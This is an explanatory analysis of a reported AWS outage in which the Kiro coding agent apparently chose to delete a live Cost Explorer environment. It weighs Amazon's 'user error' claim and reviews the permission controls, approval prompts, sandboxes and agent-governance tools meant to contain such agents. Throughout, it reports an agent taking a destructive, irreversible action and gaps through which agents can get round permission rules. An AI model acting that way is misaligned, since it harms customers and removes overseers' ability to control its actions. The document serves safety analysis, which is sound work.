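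Deletion protection would have helped if someone had turned it on and Kiro's role could not turn it off. AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted* describes a setting called termination protection, which blocks any attempt to delete a stack. It is off by default. Anyone with the right permission can disable it, and an administrator's role would normally include that permission. An agent with that role could therefore disable the protection after getting the error and try again. The setting also doesn't prevent an update that removes a nested stack (one that belongs to a larger stack), or commands that delete servers and databases one by one. This assumes that the environment was a CloudFormation stack, which Amazon has not confirmed.

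In a guide to protecting stacks, AWS recommends termination protection mainly for parts that seldom change, such as networks, because a team that often replaces its stack would have to keep switching the setting off. The guide also covers deletion policies for individual resources. If a database is marked "Retain", CloudFormation leaves it in place when deleting its stack. For some resources, engineers can instead choose "Snapshot", and CloudFormation saves a copy before deleting the resource. Neither policy would have kept Cost Explorer running if Kiro had deleted its servers, but either could have made the recovery much shorter if most of the 13 hours were spent restoring data.

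Engineers can also preview a change before making it. CloudFormation can produce a change set, which lists what an update would add, alter or remove, and Terraform has a similar feature. Previews are good at catching accidental deletions, such as when an engineer edits a database setting without realising that CloudFormation will have to replace the database. By the FT's account, though, Kiro planned the deletion from the start, so a preview would only have confirmed it. CloudFormation also doesn't require a change set before it deletes a stack, and AWS lists stack deletion as a separate permission. A team could let an agent prepare change sets and have people carry them out. That would have prevented the outage if the agent's role also had no permission to delete stacks or their contents directly.

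Separate accounts are a stronger barrier, because credentials for one AWS account don't work in another unless someone sets up access between them. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an interview sponsored by AWS, discusses isolated development accounts as safe places for agents to work. An agent can delete everything in one of these accounts without customers noticing. But the production credentials have to be somewhere the agent can't use them. Blocking Kiro from reading the credentials file isn't enough, because when Kiro runs AWS's command-line program, the program reads the file itself. AWS also suggests organization-wide policies to keep agents from taking on roles meant for people.

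The December outage shows the limits of this approach. Kiro had working credentials for China even though the regions there are separate, presumably because an engineer needed them to deal with a live problem.

AWS's *Theme 2* describes a stricter arrangement, in which people can normally sign in only to the account that runs the release pipeline, and a few have emergency access to the rest. Under these rules, an agent would have to edit a template and submit the change. According to AWS, Kiro's web version can already deliver work as a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. The deletion would then have been a proposal waiting for approval. Emergencies are harder to cover, because an engineer given emergency access might use it to run an agent.

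AWS now has its own way to tell some agents' requests from people's. Agents often connect to tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and AWS runs several MCP servers that pass agents' requests on to its services. The main one can call more than 15,000 AWS functions with the user's existing permissions. Each server adds two labels, called context keys, to the requests it passes on. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` marks a request as coming through one of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` names the server. A company can use the first key to deny all deletions requested through these servers while still letting its engineers delete things themselves. Because AWS adds the keys, users can't forge or forget them, as they could with the tag in the example above.

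The engineers probably couldn't have used these keys in December. AWS launched the first four servers as a preview at its annual conference, about two weeks before the outage, and in March 2026 it still described the keys as a recent addition. Its documentation for the China regions now lists them too.

Even now, rules that depend on the context keys would stop Kiro on only one of its two routes to AWS. Kiro can also run AWS's command-line program directly, which sends requests with the engineer's credentials but no context key, so those rules have no effect. AWS acknowledges the gap and tells customers to rely on roles with narrow permissions for direct requests, or to take away the agent's ability to run commands. The second option would make sense for an agent that only answers questions about an account, but few teams are likely to accept it for a coding agent, which needs to run commands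 to test its own code.

Companies that tried to block agents early on may also have less protection than they think. During the preview, AWS had separate permissions for using its MCP servers, which a company could deny. AWS has since retired those permissions and warns that the old deny rules no longer have any effect. Until a company rewrites its rules with the new keys, agents can use the servers with whatever permissions their users have.

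## Was it user error or AI error?

Amazon blamed the December outage on "user error, not AI error" in its reply to the Financial Times, as quoted by Engadget. Most critics accept that somebody at Amazon set up a role badly or used it carelessly, but they dispute that this rules out AI error. To rule it out, Amazon also needs to show that Kiro's behaviour made no real difference.

### The case for user error

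Amazon makes a good argument in its short statements. If the role had been as narrow as Amazon expected and had not included permission to delete, AWS would have refused Kiro's request and Cost Explorer would have stayed up, however bad the plan was.

Engineers can also make permissions fairly reliable, whereas nobody can promise that a language model will never write a destructive command or that a tired engineer will never mistype one. A sensible company assumes that both will happen and uses permissions to limit the damage. On this view, the fault was the broad role, and Kiro's plan was an ordinary hazard that the role should have contained. Engineers often reason the same way when a new hire deletes a database in the first week, and ask who gave that person so much access.

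Amazon wrote that the same issue might have arisen with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action", and told CRN that the involvement of AI was a coincidence. Kashif Nazir, a technical architect at the software company Cloudhouse, partly agreed. He told LeadDev that insecure AI-written code worried him less than "agents being handed permissions no one properly thought through". But he thought the agents mattered too. If an agent can write, test and release software by itself, he said, a sloppy decision about access becomes "an unlocked door straight to production".

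Amazon's argument works better as advice about what to fix than as an explanation of what caused the outage. A company can narrow a role's permissions in an afternoon, much faster than it can make a model's judgement dependable, so it makes sense to start with the role, but that doesn't make the role the only cause.

"User error" is also vague about who made the error. It could have been the engineer who ran Kiro, whoever wrote the role's permissions, or an administrator who gave the role to the wrong team. The spokesperson told The Stack only that an engineer "was using" the role and that its permissions were broader than expected. If the engineer didn't know how broad they were, someone else may have made the original mistake.

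### The critics' replies

A role's permission to delete an environment only makes deletion possible, so it can't explain by itself why one was deleted in December. According to the FT, Kiro judged deletion to be the best course. Amazon has not denied this and does not address it in its argument about the role.

In *Entirely Foreseeable AWS Outages*, security specialist Michał Woźniak, writing as rysiek (2026), compared Kiro with the automation tools engineers already use to manage servers, such as Ansible and Puppet. Those tools have bugs too, but they generally do the same thing each time they receive the same input, so a team can test them, find a bug and confirm that it is gone. An agent may respond to the same request with different commands, so a successful trial is weaker evidence about the next run. Woźniak concluded that this unpredictability is the last thing an engineer should want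 in a tool that manages production.

The difference is real, but he overstates it. An undetected timing bug in conventional software caused AWS's October outage. People also vary in how they respond to the same problem, yet companies let them repair live systems. An unpredictable plan is much less dangerous if a competent person reviews it before it runs.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* calls the Amazon outage an "object lesson" in using agents without extensive human oversight. Its claim that agents can't reason about cause and effect or foresee what their decisions will do is too strong. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent investigating a fault in a live AI service. In under 14 minutes, the agent narrowed the fault to two possible causes, ruled out the competing explanations and recommended a next step. That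 takes a fair amount of reasoning about cause and effect, though Somarouthu's team works on Kiro and was describing its own success, eight months after the outage.

The team still left the decision to the engineer on call. Almost 97% of the agent's actions only read information, and Somarouthu wrote that the rest "can be gated", meaning held until approved. So this AWS team trusts its agent's diagnosis but treats how much the agent can do without approval as a design choice. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the December outage was "not an AI autonomy issue".

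The security blog flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* objected to the word "misconfigured". It argued that if Amazon routinely gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, Kiro's access was company practice and not a mistake. But Amazon could have deliberately let Kiro use an engineer's role and still have given that role broader permissions than it intended. A better objection is that an engineer who maintains Cost Explorer might well need permission to delete parts of it. If the role would have allowed the deletion even when correctly configured, the misconfiguration did not matter. Amazon has never published what the role was meant to allow.

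Quinn's main complaint was inconsistency. He wrote that Amazon calls AI innovative when it works and blames people when it fails, which makes the AI "Schrödinger's engineer", at once the future of software and uninvolved in every incident. Eight months later, Amazon's *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) credited thousands of autonomous agents with "every line of code" in a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. If Amazon can credit agents with writing a product, it can also count an agent among the causes of an outage, even though people set up the agents in both cases.

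This is a fair criticism of how Amazon communicates, but it isn't evidence about the December outage, since a self-serving explanation can still be correct. Quinn doesn't think that AI coding tools are "uniquely dangerous". It bothered him that Amazon's reflex was to correct a newspaper. He thinks a healthy engineering culture would have conceded the tool's part and explained what it was changing. Amazon did announce changes in the same blog post, but it conceded nothing about Kiro.

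The senior AWS employee who called the outages "entirely foreseeable" made a different and perhaps more damaging accusation. If it was predictable that an agent would sometimes choose badly and that some roles would be too broad, then the people who let agents work on production "without intervention" are responsible for not planning for both. On this view, it matters much less whether the engineer or Kiro made the worse mistake.

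### Changing one condition at a time

One way to test these arguments is to change a single condition and ask whether Cost Explorer would still have gone down.

If the role had not allowed deletion, AWS would have refused Kiro's request, and this outage probably would not have happened. Kiro might still have tried something else, and permission to change settings can be enough to break a service. Cost Explorer would probably also have stayed up if Kiro had kept the same role but planned a smaller repair, such as correcting one setting. The reasoning that makes the role a cause makes Kiro's plan a cause as well, so Amazon can't use the misconfigured role to show that AI was not a cause.

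Suppose a careful engineer had been working with the same broad permissions but without Kiro. Even if Cost Explorer was so badly broken that she decided to rebuild it, she would probably have built the replacement first, or at least asked a colleague.

But AWS has lost live data before because a careless person had too much access. According to AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012), a developer accidentally ran a maintenance process against the production data of Elastic Load Balancing, the service that spreads traffic across customers' servers. The process deleted records that the control plane needed to manage the load balancers. The developer didn't notice, and other engineers spent hours trying to work out why customers could create new load balancers but not manage existing ones. At worst, the fault affected 6.8% of running load balancers, and AWS needed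 almost 24 hours to restore normal service.

The access controls were also wrong in that case. AWS normally blocked all access to production data but had made an exception for a few developers. Their access should have required approval for each use, but AWS had mistakenly made it permanent. AWS concluded that requiring approval would have prevented the deletion.

This is the best evidence for Amazon's claim about "manual action", but oddly, Amazon did not use it. It also supports the employee who called the outages foreseeable, because AWS had publicly described much the same weakness 13 years earlier.

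But the developer in 2012 caused the deletion by accident, by running the wrong process, whereas Kiro, by the FT's account, selected deleting the environment as the right repair. A role with stricter permissions would have prevented both deletions. Clearer labels or a warning might have been enough for the developer, who would have stopped on seeing the word "production". They would do less against an agent that has already identified what it is deleting and selected deletion as the repair.

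Finally, suppose that the engineers had used an ordinary script. On the morning of 28 February 2017, engineers at S3, Amazon's storage service, were investigating why its billing system was running slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), one of them followed established instructions to run a command that would remove a few servers, but entered one of the inputs incorrectly. The command removed many more servers than intended, including some that S3 needed to find and store customers' files. Two parts of the service had to restart completely, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years, and S3 took a little over four hours to recover. Other AWS services that depended on S3 also failed, so a small mistake with an ordinary tool did far more harm than Kiro did.

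But the S3 tool did what it was designed to do, on a larger scale than the engineer wanted. A script deletes an environment only if somebody has written a deletion into it or told it to perform one. Colleagues can read the script or command beforehand and try it on a test system. When an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault, the agent may write the deletion itself, only minutes or seconds before running it.

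Amazon is therefore right that a broad role is dangerous with any tool, and that people and scripts have caused similar outages. But the fact that such an outage "could occur" without AI doesn't make Kiro's involvement a coincidence. For that, the environment would have to have been about as likely to disappear without Kiro, and neither of AWS's earlier outages shows that. Woźniak quotes Amazon as telling the FT that it had not seen evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if that is true on average, it doesn't establish what caused this outage. If Kiro did write and carry out the plan to delete the environment, its involvement was not a coincidence.

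### The request for confirmation

Amazon's statement mentioned both the role's permissions and Kiro's own request for confirmation, but said what went wrong only with the permissions. A broad role explains why AWS accepted the deletion, but not why Kiro's request for confirmation failed to stop it.

CRN took Amazon to mean that the AI had not bypassed any human engineers. Amazon may well have meant this, but it described only Kiro's default behaviour. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. That probably confuses Kiro's request for approval, which goes to one user, with Amazon's internal rule on second approvals.

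The simplest possibility is that Kiro requested permission to delete the environment and an engineer approved. If the request plainly described deleting a live environment, Amazon's case for user error is strong, although Kiro would still have proposed a bad plan. If the request was one of 30 similar ones in an hour, or called a script whose name didn't suggest a deletion, the tool's design made the engineer's mistake easy to make.

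An engineer might also have set Kiro in advance to run some or all commands without asking for approval. Kiro's *Security considerations*, updated in June 2026, warns users of the terminal version not to do this in production. If the same warning was in place in December 2025, an engineer who ignored it made a serious mistake. But the outage would still clearly have been an autonomy issue, because someone had let an agent delete things without asking.

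It's also possible that Kiro should have asked and did not, because of a bug or because Amazon's engineers were using an internal version with different defaults. There is no evidence for this, and Amazon's statement suggests otherwise but doesn't quite rule it out. AWS's documentation is also inconsistent about the default. According to its security page, Kiro asks before running untrusted commands, but its Autopilot page describes an agent that can run commands and make architectural decisions "without asking for approval at each step". Both pages date from 2026, but an engineer who had read only one of them could easily have had the wrong idea of when Kiro would stop and ask.

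The documentation for Kiro's terminal version warns that the agent "may interpret your requests in unexpected ways" and could delete production resources. In one example, a user asks it to "optimize my EC2 instances" (virtual servers rented from AWS), and it shuts down servers that are in use. An ordinary script wouldn't need this warning. AWS evidently regards misunderstanding as a risk of the product itself, separate from the user's permissions.

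According to the same page, users are "responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." That may be a reasonable rule, since an agent can't pay compensation or lose its job. But the rule assigns responsibility for an outage without identifying its cause, and the term "user error" confuses the two.

### "Human error" in accident research

Researchers who study accidents in aviation and medicine have argued for decades about the label "human error". Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* opens with the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, who fired his assistant in 1796 because the assistant's observations didn't match his own. The astronomer Bessel later compared many observers and found that they all differed from one another. The method required them to listen to a clock while watching a star cross a line in the telescope, and people combined the two in different ways, a difficulty that remained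 after Maskelyne fired the assistant.

Their other early case comes from 1947, when investigators were blaming pilots for military air crashes. Fitts and Jones studied the cockpits and found that pilots often misread certain instruments or reached for the wrong control, especially when busy, though they usually noticed in time. The solution was to redesign the displays and controls.

Woods and Cook observe that the search for causes tends to stop at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. They want investigators who find "human error" to go on to ask what made the error likely. In Amazon's case, that would mean asking how an engineer got a role broader than anyone expected, why nobody noticed, and why Kiro could use all of the role's permissions.

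The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that it is "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a single root cause. Complex systems have many defences, so a serious failure needs several faults at once, each harmless alone. The December outage fits this fairly well. It seems to have needed a role with broad permissions, an agent that could use it, a plan to delete the environment, a confirmation that somebody gave or had switched off, and no second approval. If any one of these had been different, Cost Explorer might have stayed up.

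The psychologist James Reason pictured such defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only when the holes line up. *It is time to talk about people*, an article on healthcare safety, describes his distinction between a "person approach", which blames whoever was nearest to the error, and a "system approach", which looks at everything that contributed. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* contrasts Reason's picture with a model from the 1930s that treated accidents as a row of falling dominoes, most of them concerned with a person's faults. Investigators tend to find what their approach leads them to look for, so one who uses the domino model will probably conclude that a person was at fault.

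This research counts against the critics as well as Amazon. If Kiro sent the delete command, it was closest to the accident, and stopping at "AI error" would repeat the mistake that Woods and Cook describe. Their idea of "local rationality" is more useful. People usually do what makes sense given what they know and what they are trying to achieve, so an investigator should reconstruct how the situation looked to them at the time. Woods and Cook note in passing that machine problem-solvers have limits too. Kiro's investigators would want to know what text the model had received about the fault, and whether any of it indicated that customers were using the system.

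Hindsight also makes the plan look worse. In one experiment that Woods and Cook describe, anaesthetists judged identical care substandard more often when they read that the patient had fared badly. "Delete and recreate the environment" sounds absurd after a 13-hour outage, but the engineers might have been impressed if the rebuild had taken four minutes. The employee's word "foreseeable" deserves some suspicion because it also came after the event, though AWS's conclusions from 2012 don't depend on hindsight about Kiro.

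Many software companies try to avoid these traps with blameless postmortems. Reviewers set out what people did and knew, but nobody is punished, partly so that engineers will be honest about their mistakes. The reviewers then look for why one mistake could do so much damage. AWS's account of the S3 outage is a good example. It doesn't name the engineer, and it covers the incorrect input in a sentence. It focuses on the fault in the tool, which "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and blocked it from taking capacity below a safe minimum.

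By that standard, Amazon might have written in February that its access rules and Kiro's settings had allowed an agent to delete a live environment, instead of writing "user error". Its internal review may still have been blameless, since the company named no one and announced changes to access but no discipline. Amazon's wording changed when its shopping site failed in March. Fortune quotes the company as saying that "our systems allowed" a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

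### Interests and missing evidence

Amazon has a large commercial interest in the answer. If the fault was in an access role, customers can check their own roles and keep buying Kiro, but if it was in the agent's judgement, every customer has the same problem. According to GeekWire, AWS had earned $12.5 billion in operating income in the previous quarter. It has since expanded the Kiro range with a product meant to work around the clock, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026). This doesn't make Amazon's account false, but it is a good reason not to take its "not AI" claim on trust.

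The FT's sources may have had motives too. According to Techzine, the incidents had raised doubts inside Amazon about the rollout of autonomous AI tools, and employees with such doubts might prefer a story in which the tool is to blame. Four sources are stronger evidence than one only if they learned of the deletion independently, and readers can't tell whether any of them was present or whether all four had heard the same account from a colleague. They had an obvious reason to stay anonymous, since they were talking about their employer, and most of the coverage didn't name Amazon's spokespeople either.

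Later sources add little. The AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause, but a program assigned that label, and the five reports behind the entry are Amazon's rebuttal and articles about the same dispute.

Amazon almost certainly has the records that would settle most of this question. The log of the Kiro session, if the engineers kept it, would contain their request, Kiro's plan, each command, and any confirmation they gave. If they asked Kiro to rebuild the environment, Amazon's explanation is largely right. If they asked it to fix a small fault and it deleted the environment without asking anyone, Amazon's claim that this was "not an AI autonomy issue" is indefensible. An approval in the log would suggest shared responsibility, and the engineer's share would depend on what Kiro's request for approval showed.

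Comparing the role's permissions before and after Amazon corrected them would also help settle the question. If the corrected role can still delete the environment, the deletion did not depend on the misconfiguration.

Amazon could safely repeat the event by giving the same version of Kiro the same request a few hundred times in a copy of the environment and counting how often it deleted everything. One deletion in 300 runs would look like a rare mistake of the kind permissions exist to contain. If Kiro deleted everything in half the runs, it was unfit for the job, whatever permissions the engineers gave it.

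## What did AWS change afterwards?

Amazon wrote in a February blog post that it had added "numerous safeguards" after the December outage, including "mandatory peer review for production access". It also told the Financial Times about staff training, according to The Decoder and Techzine. Amazon has not publicly named any other safeguards, and it did not say when these two took effect or what the training covers.

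Adding these measures after the outage is weak evidence against Amazon's claim of user error, though The Decoder thought the two were hard to reconcile. Companies often add checks after ordinary human mistakes, and a second reviewer can catch a bad command whether a person or an agent wrote it. But if a misconfigured role was the whole problem, the obvious remedy was to correct the role and look for others like it. Amazon presumably did that, though it did not list it among the safeguards.

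### What "peer review for production access" could mean

The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's access to production. It is also unclear whether a colleague must approve only an engineer's request to take on a production role, or each change before it runs. Under the first reading, the engineer, and any agent using her credentials, could work without further review until the session ended. The word "access" suggests this reading.

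Amazon hasn't said whether the rule applies to every AWS team, or whether an on-call engineer can skip it in an emergency. The rule may not cover the Chinese companies that operate the Beijing and Ningxia regions, or the parts of Amazon outside AWS, where Amazon says the second incident happened. It probably applies whatever tool an engineer uses. In March, Fortune reported that Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, although that dispute was about the shopping site.

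If the rule covers only access, it probably would not have prevented the December outage. The engineers wanted access to fix something in production, so a colleague would have had little reason to refuse. Kiro had not yet produced its plan, so the colleague could not have objected to the deletion. At best, the colleague might have noticed that the role was too broad. In the 2012 load-balancer outage, by contrast, the developer had not meant to touch production data, so having to ask for access would have exposed the mistake.

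A rule that covered each change would have been much more useful. Someone who knew Cost Explorer would have seen the deletion before it ran and could have asked about backups, or why Kiro wasn't building the replacement first. But an agent can run dozens of commands while investigating a fault, and a colleague can't follow them all. A team could reduce the work by requiring approval only for commands that change something, though Amazon has not said it does this.

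Training might have helped if an engineer had switched off Kiro's requests for confirmation, or approved the deletion without reading the request. It would have helped less if the request was hard to understand, or if nobody knew how broad the role's permissions were. People also forget their training, especially at the end of a long shift, so changing the tool, as AWS did after the 2017 S3 outage, usually works for longer.

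### Changes to Kiro

Amazon's February statement did not mention any change to Kiro. AWS has since altered Kiro's permission checks but has not publicly connected those changes with the outage. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) gave a different reason for letting a model approve routine actions, which was that users were tired of approving them.

Giri and Raina looked at one week of interactive sessions in Kiro's terminal version. The agent paused for permission on 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned off permission requests from the start, a setting that Giri and Raina described as risky for production work.

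These figures make it more believable that an engineer approved the deletion out of habit, or that Kiro didn't need approval, but they date from 2026 and don't show what the engineers did in December 2025.

"Approve for me" should leave users with fewer requests to read, and perhaps they will read those more carefully. But it would stop a deletion like the one in December only if the reviewing model identified the environment as live. The reviewer currently runs on an Anthropic model, and if the agent does too, both may well make the same mistakes.

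### One AWS team's agent for production incidents

By August 2026, at least one AWS team was using Kiro unattended to investigate production incidents, under much tighter limits than the engineers seem to have set in December. Somarouthu's team maintains the service that carries Kiro users' requests to language models. When an alarm goes off, monitoring software opens a ticket and another program starts a Kiro session. Kiro searches logs in several AWS accounts, tests competing explanations and posts a diagnosis on the ticket. The engineer on call then decides what to do.

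The agent completes about 250 of these investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. In one, errors on a new model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to its request's routing record and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated groups of servers. That led the team to a hidden bug in software the service depended on. Somarouthu wrote that an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident.

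Every unattended session starts with a read-only role, and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. The software keeps a list of the roles a session may use, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. It also creates new credentials for each session and limits them to the task the agent has declared. These limits would have prevented the agent from deleting Cost Explorer's environment.

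The declared task is a weaker protection than the list of roles, because the agent writes the declaration. If the agent misdiagnoses an incident, it may request more access than it needs. The list of roles would still keep it from getting administrator rights, whatever reasons it gave.

The team also gives the agent written rules for particular actions. It may draft a code change without asking, because a person will review the draft anyway. It must never resolve a ticket or change its severity, which only humans may do. The team arrived at these rules partly by correcting the agent, in the same week, for asking too often and for doing too much. The rules are text that the model reads, so they work only if the model follows them, while AWS's permissions don't depend on the model's compliance.

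Somarouthu acknowledged that one outdated line in a reference document misled the agent on several tickets before a person noticed. After a bad session, the team now looks for the document that misled the agent and corrects it. A separate program that saved engineers' corrections for later sessions also stored raw ticket comments whenever a session was interrupted, and the agent later treated those comments as advice. The team added a check on what the program saves and a nightly clean-up.

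Early versions of the agent also showed other teams every step of their work, which those teams found tiresome. The agent's confident but incomplete answers caused more trouble. The team now requires the agent to rule out competing explanations before giving a conclusion, and Somarouthu wrote that this helped more than any model upgrade.

The agent completes 250 investigations a month, but Somarouthu gave no figure for how often its diagnoses were right. A read-only agent can still cause an outage indirectly if an engineer follows a bad recommendation.

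This is one team's account of its own work, on a blog that promotes Kiro, and other AWS teams may use agents differently. Somarouthu did not mention the December outage, and no public source links the agent's design to it. The team may simply have followed AWS's general advice on narrow permissions.

### More work for agents

AWS also gave agents more to do during 2026. It sells AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents in customers' systems and proposes repairs, and it has published a sample system in which Kiro writes the repair. In the sample, an alarm starts DevOps Agent, which looks for the cause and produces a plan. Another program passes the plan to Kiro, which edits the application's code or its CloudFormation template and opens a pull request. A pipeline releases the change once a developer approves the request, which is the only step that needs a person.

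Nobody is present to confirm Kiro's commands in this system, so AWS approves categories of them in advance, including shell commands. But Kiro's repair reaches production only through the pull request and the pipeline, which is a big improvement on running commands directly on a live system.

Kiro has written instructions to change no more than three files and to delete nothing. AWS's automatic checks cover the number of files changed, a list of protected files and syntax errors, but AWS lists no check for deletions. Kiro could therefore still cause a live database to be deleted by removing it from a template, without deleting any file. This leaves the developer who reads the pull request as the main protection against a repeat of the December outage.

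The developer also has to judge whether the repair addresses the right problem. AWS says customers and partners reported that DevOps Agent identified the cause with up to 94% accuracy during its preview. Even at 94%, Kiro would repair the wrong problem in about one case in 17.

Meanwhile, Amazon's engineers were adopting Kiro Crew, which runs several Kiro agents on longer jobs. AWS released it as open-source software in August 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). It began as a side project by three Amazon employees who wanted to start a task, leave and come back to finished work. The Kiro team reported that more than 39,000 Amazon "builders" had adopted it in under six months. Its agents can investigate incidents, sort tickets and keep a migration running overnight.

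Kiro Crew runs agents in a sandbox that separates them from the rest of the computer, blocks commands by default, hides credentials and keeps a signed log of every action. Users can also require approval for tool requests. The log would make it much easier for investigators to reconstruct an outage like the one in December, if the company kept it and shared it.

In an interview for *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, said that an engineer on the Kiro team may now have as many as 50 agents planning, writing, reviewing and fixing code at once. One person probably could not read every command from that many agents. Kam separates "two-way door" decisions, which are easy to undo, from "one-way door" decisions, which are hard to undo and deserve more scrutiny. Her examples concern product design, but deleting a live environment without a ready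 replacement would clearly be a one-way door decision.

Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* describes teams that leave agents running overnight and review the code in the morning. Some of them write only 1–2% of their code by hand.

The AWS Emulator team went further and dropped human code review. Goldberg wrote in November that the team "hasn't written or reviewed any of the code". It relied instead on tests of how AWS behaves, which agents wrote and revised until they passed against the real AWS. The agents then wrote an imitation of AWS that had to pass the same tests. Kiro produced a usable first version of one service in 15 minutes and the rest over a weekend, though turning that into a product took much longer.

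This method works because the real AWS provides correct answers to check against. An engineer repairing a live service has no working copy to compare it with, at least if the fault is new. The emulator also runs on a developer's own computer, so a bad bug might waste a day of testing but wouldn't take down a service that customers share. AWS's decision to skip human review there is therefore weak evidence of what it would allow in production.

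### Agent safety at re:Invent 2026

Almost exactly a year after the outage, AWS made trust in agents a main theme of re:Invent, its annual conference. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, said that customers often keep agents out of production because they don't trust them. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes him as saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per loop has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops.

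Garman's arithmetic is roughly right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%. But his argument assumes that any error ruins the whole job. Agents recover from many errors. For example, a mistyped command usually returns an error message, and the agent can try again. His argument is much stronger for actions like deletion, where a single error can ruin the job.

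AWS's main response was Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against a company's rules. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Greenlight starts by denying an agent all tools and network connections, and the company decides which to allow. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures and records. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to find conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't. Before approving a new rule, the company can see which past actions the rule would have blocked. Once the rule is approved, software outside the agent checks each tool call, so the agent can't change or bypass the rules.

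*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight also looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. That is close to what Amazon says went wrong in December. AWS already used automated reasoning in another product, IAM Access Analyzer, to work out who can reach which resources.

A rule against deleting production stacks would have blocked Kiro's plan if Kiro's commands had gone through Greenlight, but they might not go through it even now. Greenlight enforces its rules in two places, a gateway for agents' tool calls and an open-source sandbox called Strands Box. Developers can write Greenlight rules from inside Kiro, but an agent that runs commands directly on an engineer's laptop, outside the sandbox, would seem to avoid the checks.

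The proofs also cover only the rules that a company approves. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) describes an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers. Greenlight proposed a rule that no passenger be left stranded and proved that it held. A team that repairs live services might allow its agent to delete things because repairs sometimes require it. Greenlight could then prove that the agent always obeyed the team's rules, even though the agent could still delete the wrong environment.

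Another announcement, Project Code Confidence, has more to do with the October 2025 outage than with Kiro. It combines language models with mathematical proof to find rare bugs, including ones that appear only when several programs run at once. Wheatley reports in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (2026) that AWS tried it on 22 open-source projects and found numerous flaws, including one that could have charged customers twice. AWS also plans to use it on its own services, including DynamoDB, where the October outage began with a timing bug.

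AWS also previewed a way to give each agent its own identity in AWS's permission system, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Of the announcements, this one comes closest to addressing Amazon's reported practice of letting AI tools share an engineer's permissions. With separate identities, a company could let an engineer delete an environment but forbid her agent from deleting it, without relying on her team to label each of the agent's sessions. As with the tags, an agent that could reach the engineer's own credentials could still get around the rule.

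## What went wrong on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026?

Amazon's shopping site and app failed several times in early March 2026, about two weeks after Amazon's public dispute with the Financial Times over Kiro. These failures were in Amazon's retail business, not in AWS. Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant older than Kiro, seems to have contributed to one of them. Most of the coverage just calls it Q. The largest outage lost Amazon millions of orders and, on the available evidence, had nothing to do with AI.

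Some accounts still include AWS among the systems affected. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, attributes failures in both the online store and AWS to AI-assisted code. The OECD marks that description as AI-generated, and Amazon has called the claim about AWS false.

Some outside evidence supports Amazon on this point. Rooprai (2026) reported for Reuters that on the day of the largest failure, users logged only minor AWS disruptions on Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages. A large AWS failure, like the one in October 2025, would also have taken down many other companies' sites. AWS had a serious problem that week because drone strikes had damaged some of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but Rooprai treated that as separate.

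### 2 March: wrong delivery times

Most of what is known about the individual outages comes from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. According to those documents, which NDTV summarised, Amazon's checkout showed customers the wrong delivery times on 2 March. Amazon counted about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across its marketplaces worldwide.

A wrong delivery time can lose a sale even when every page loads. Someone who needs a present by Friday won't order it if the site shows delivery the following Tuesday. Amazon hasn't said whether the times were too late or too early. If some were too early, customers would have ordered and then waited longer than expected, and the count of lost orders wouldn't include their purchases.

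Business Insider reported that Amazon's staff had listed Q as one of the primary contributors to this outage. Tech Brew (2026) also cited the document as linking a store outage to Q. "Contributor" is a weaker word than "cause", and the coverage doesn't list the other contributors.

Amazon has briefly described what is probably the same incident. In a blog post on 11 March, it wrote that one recent outage involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon didn't name the tool or give the date of the outage, but it said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools in any way. So if Business Insider's document is right about Q, the incident with the wiki must be the outage of 2 March.

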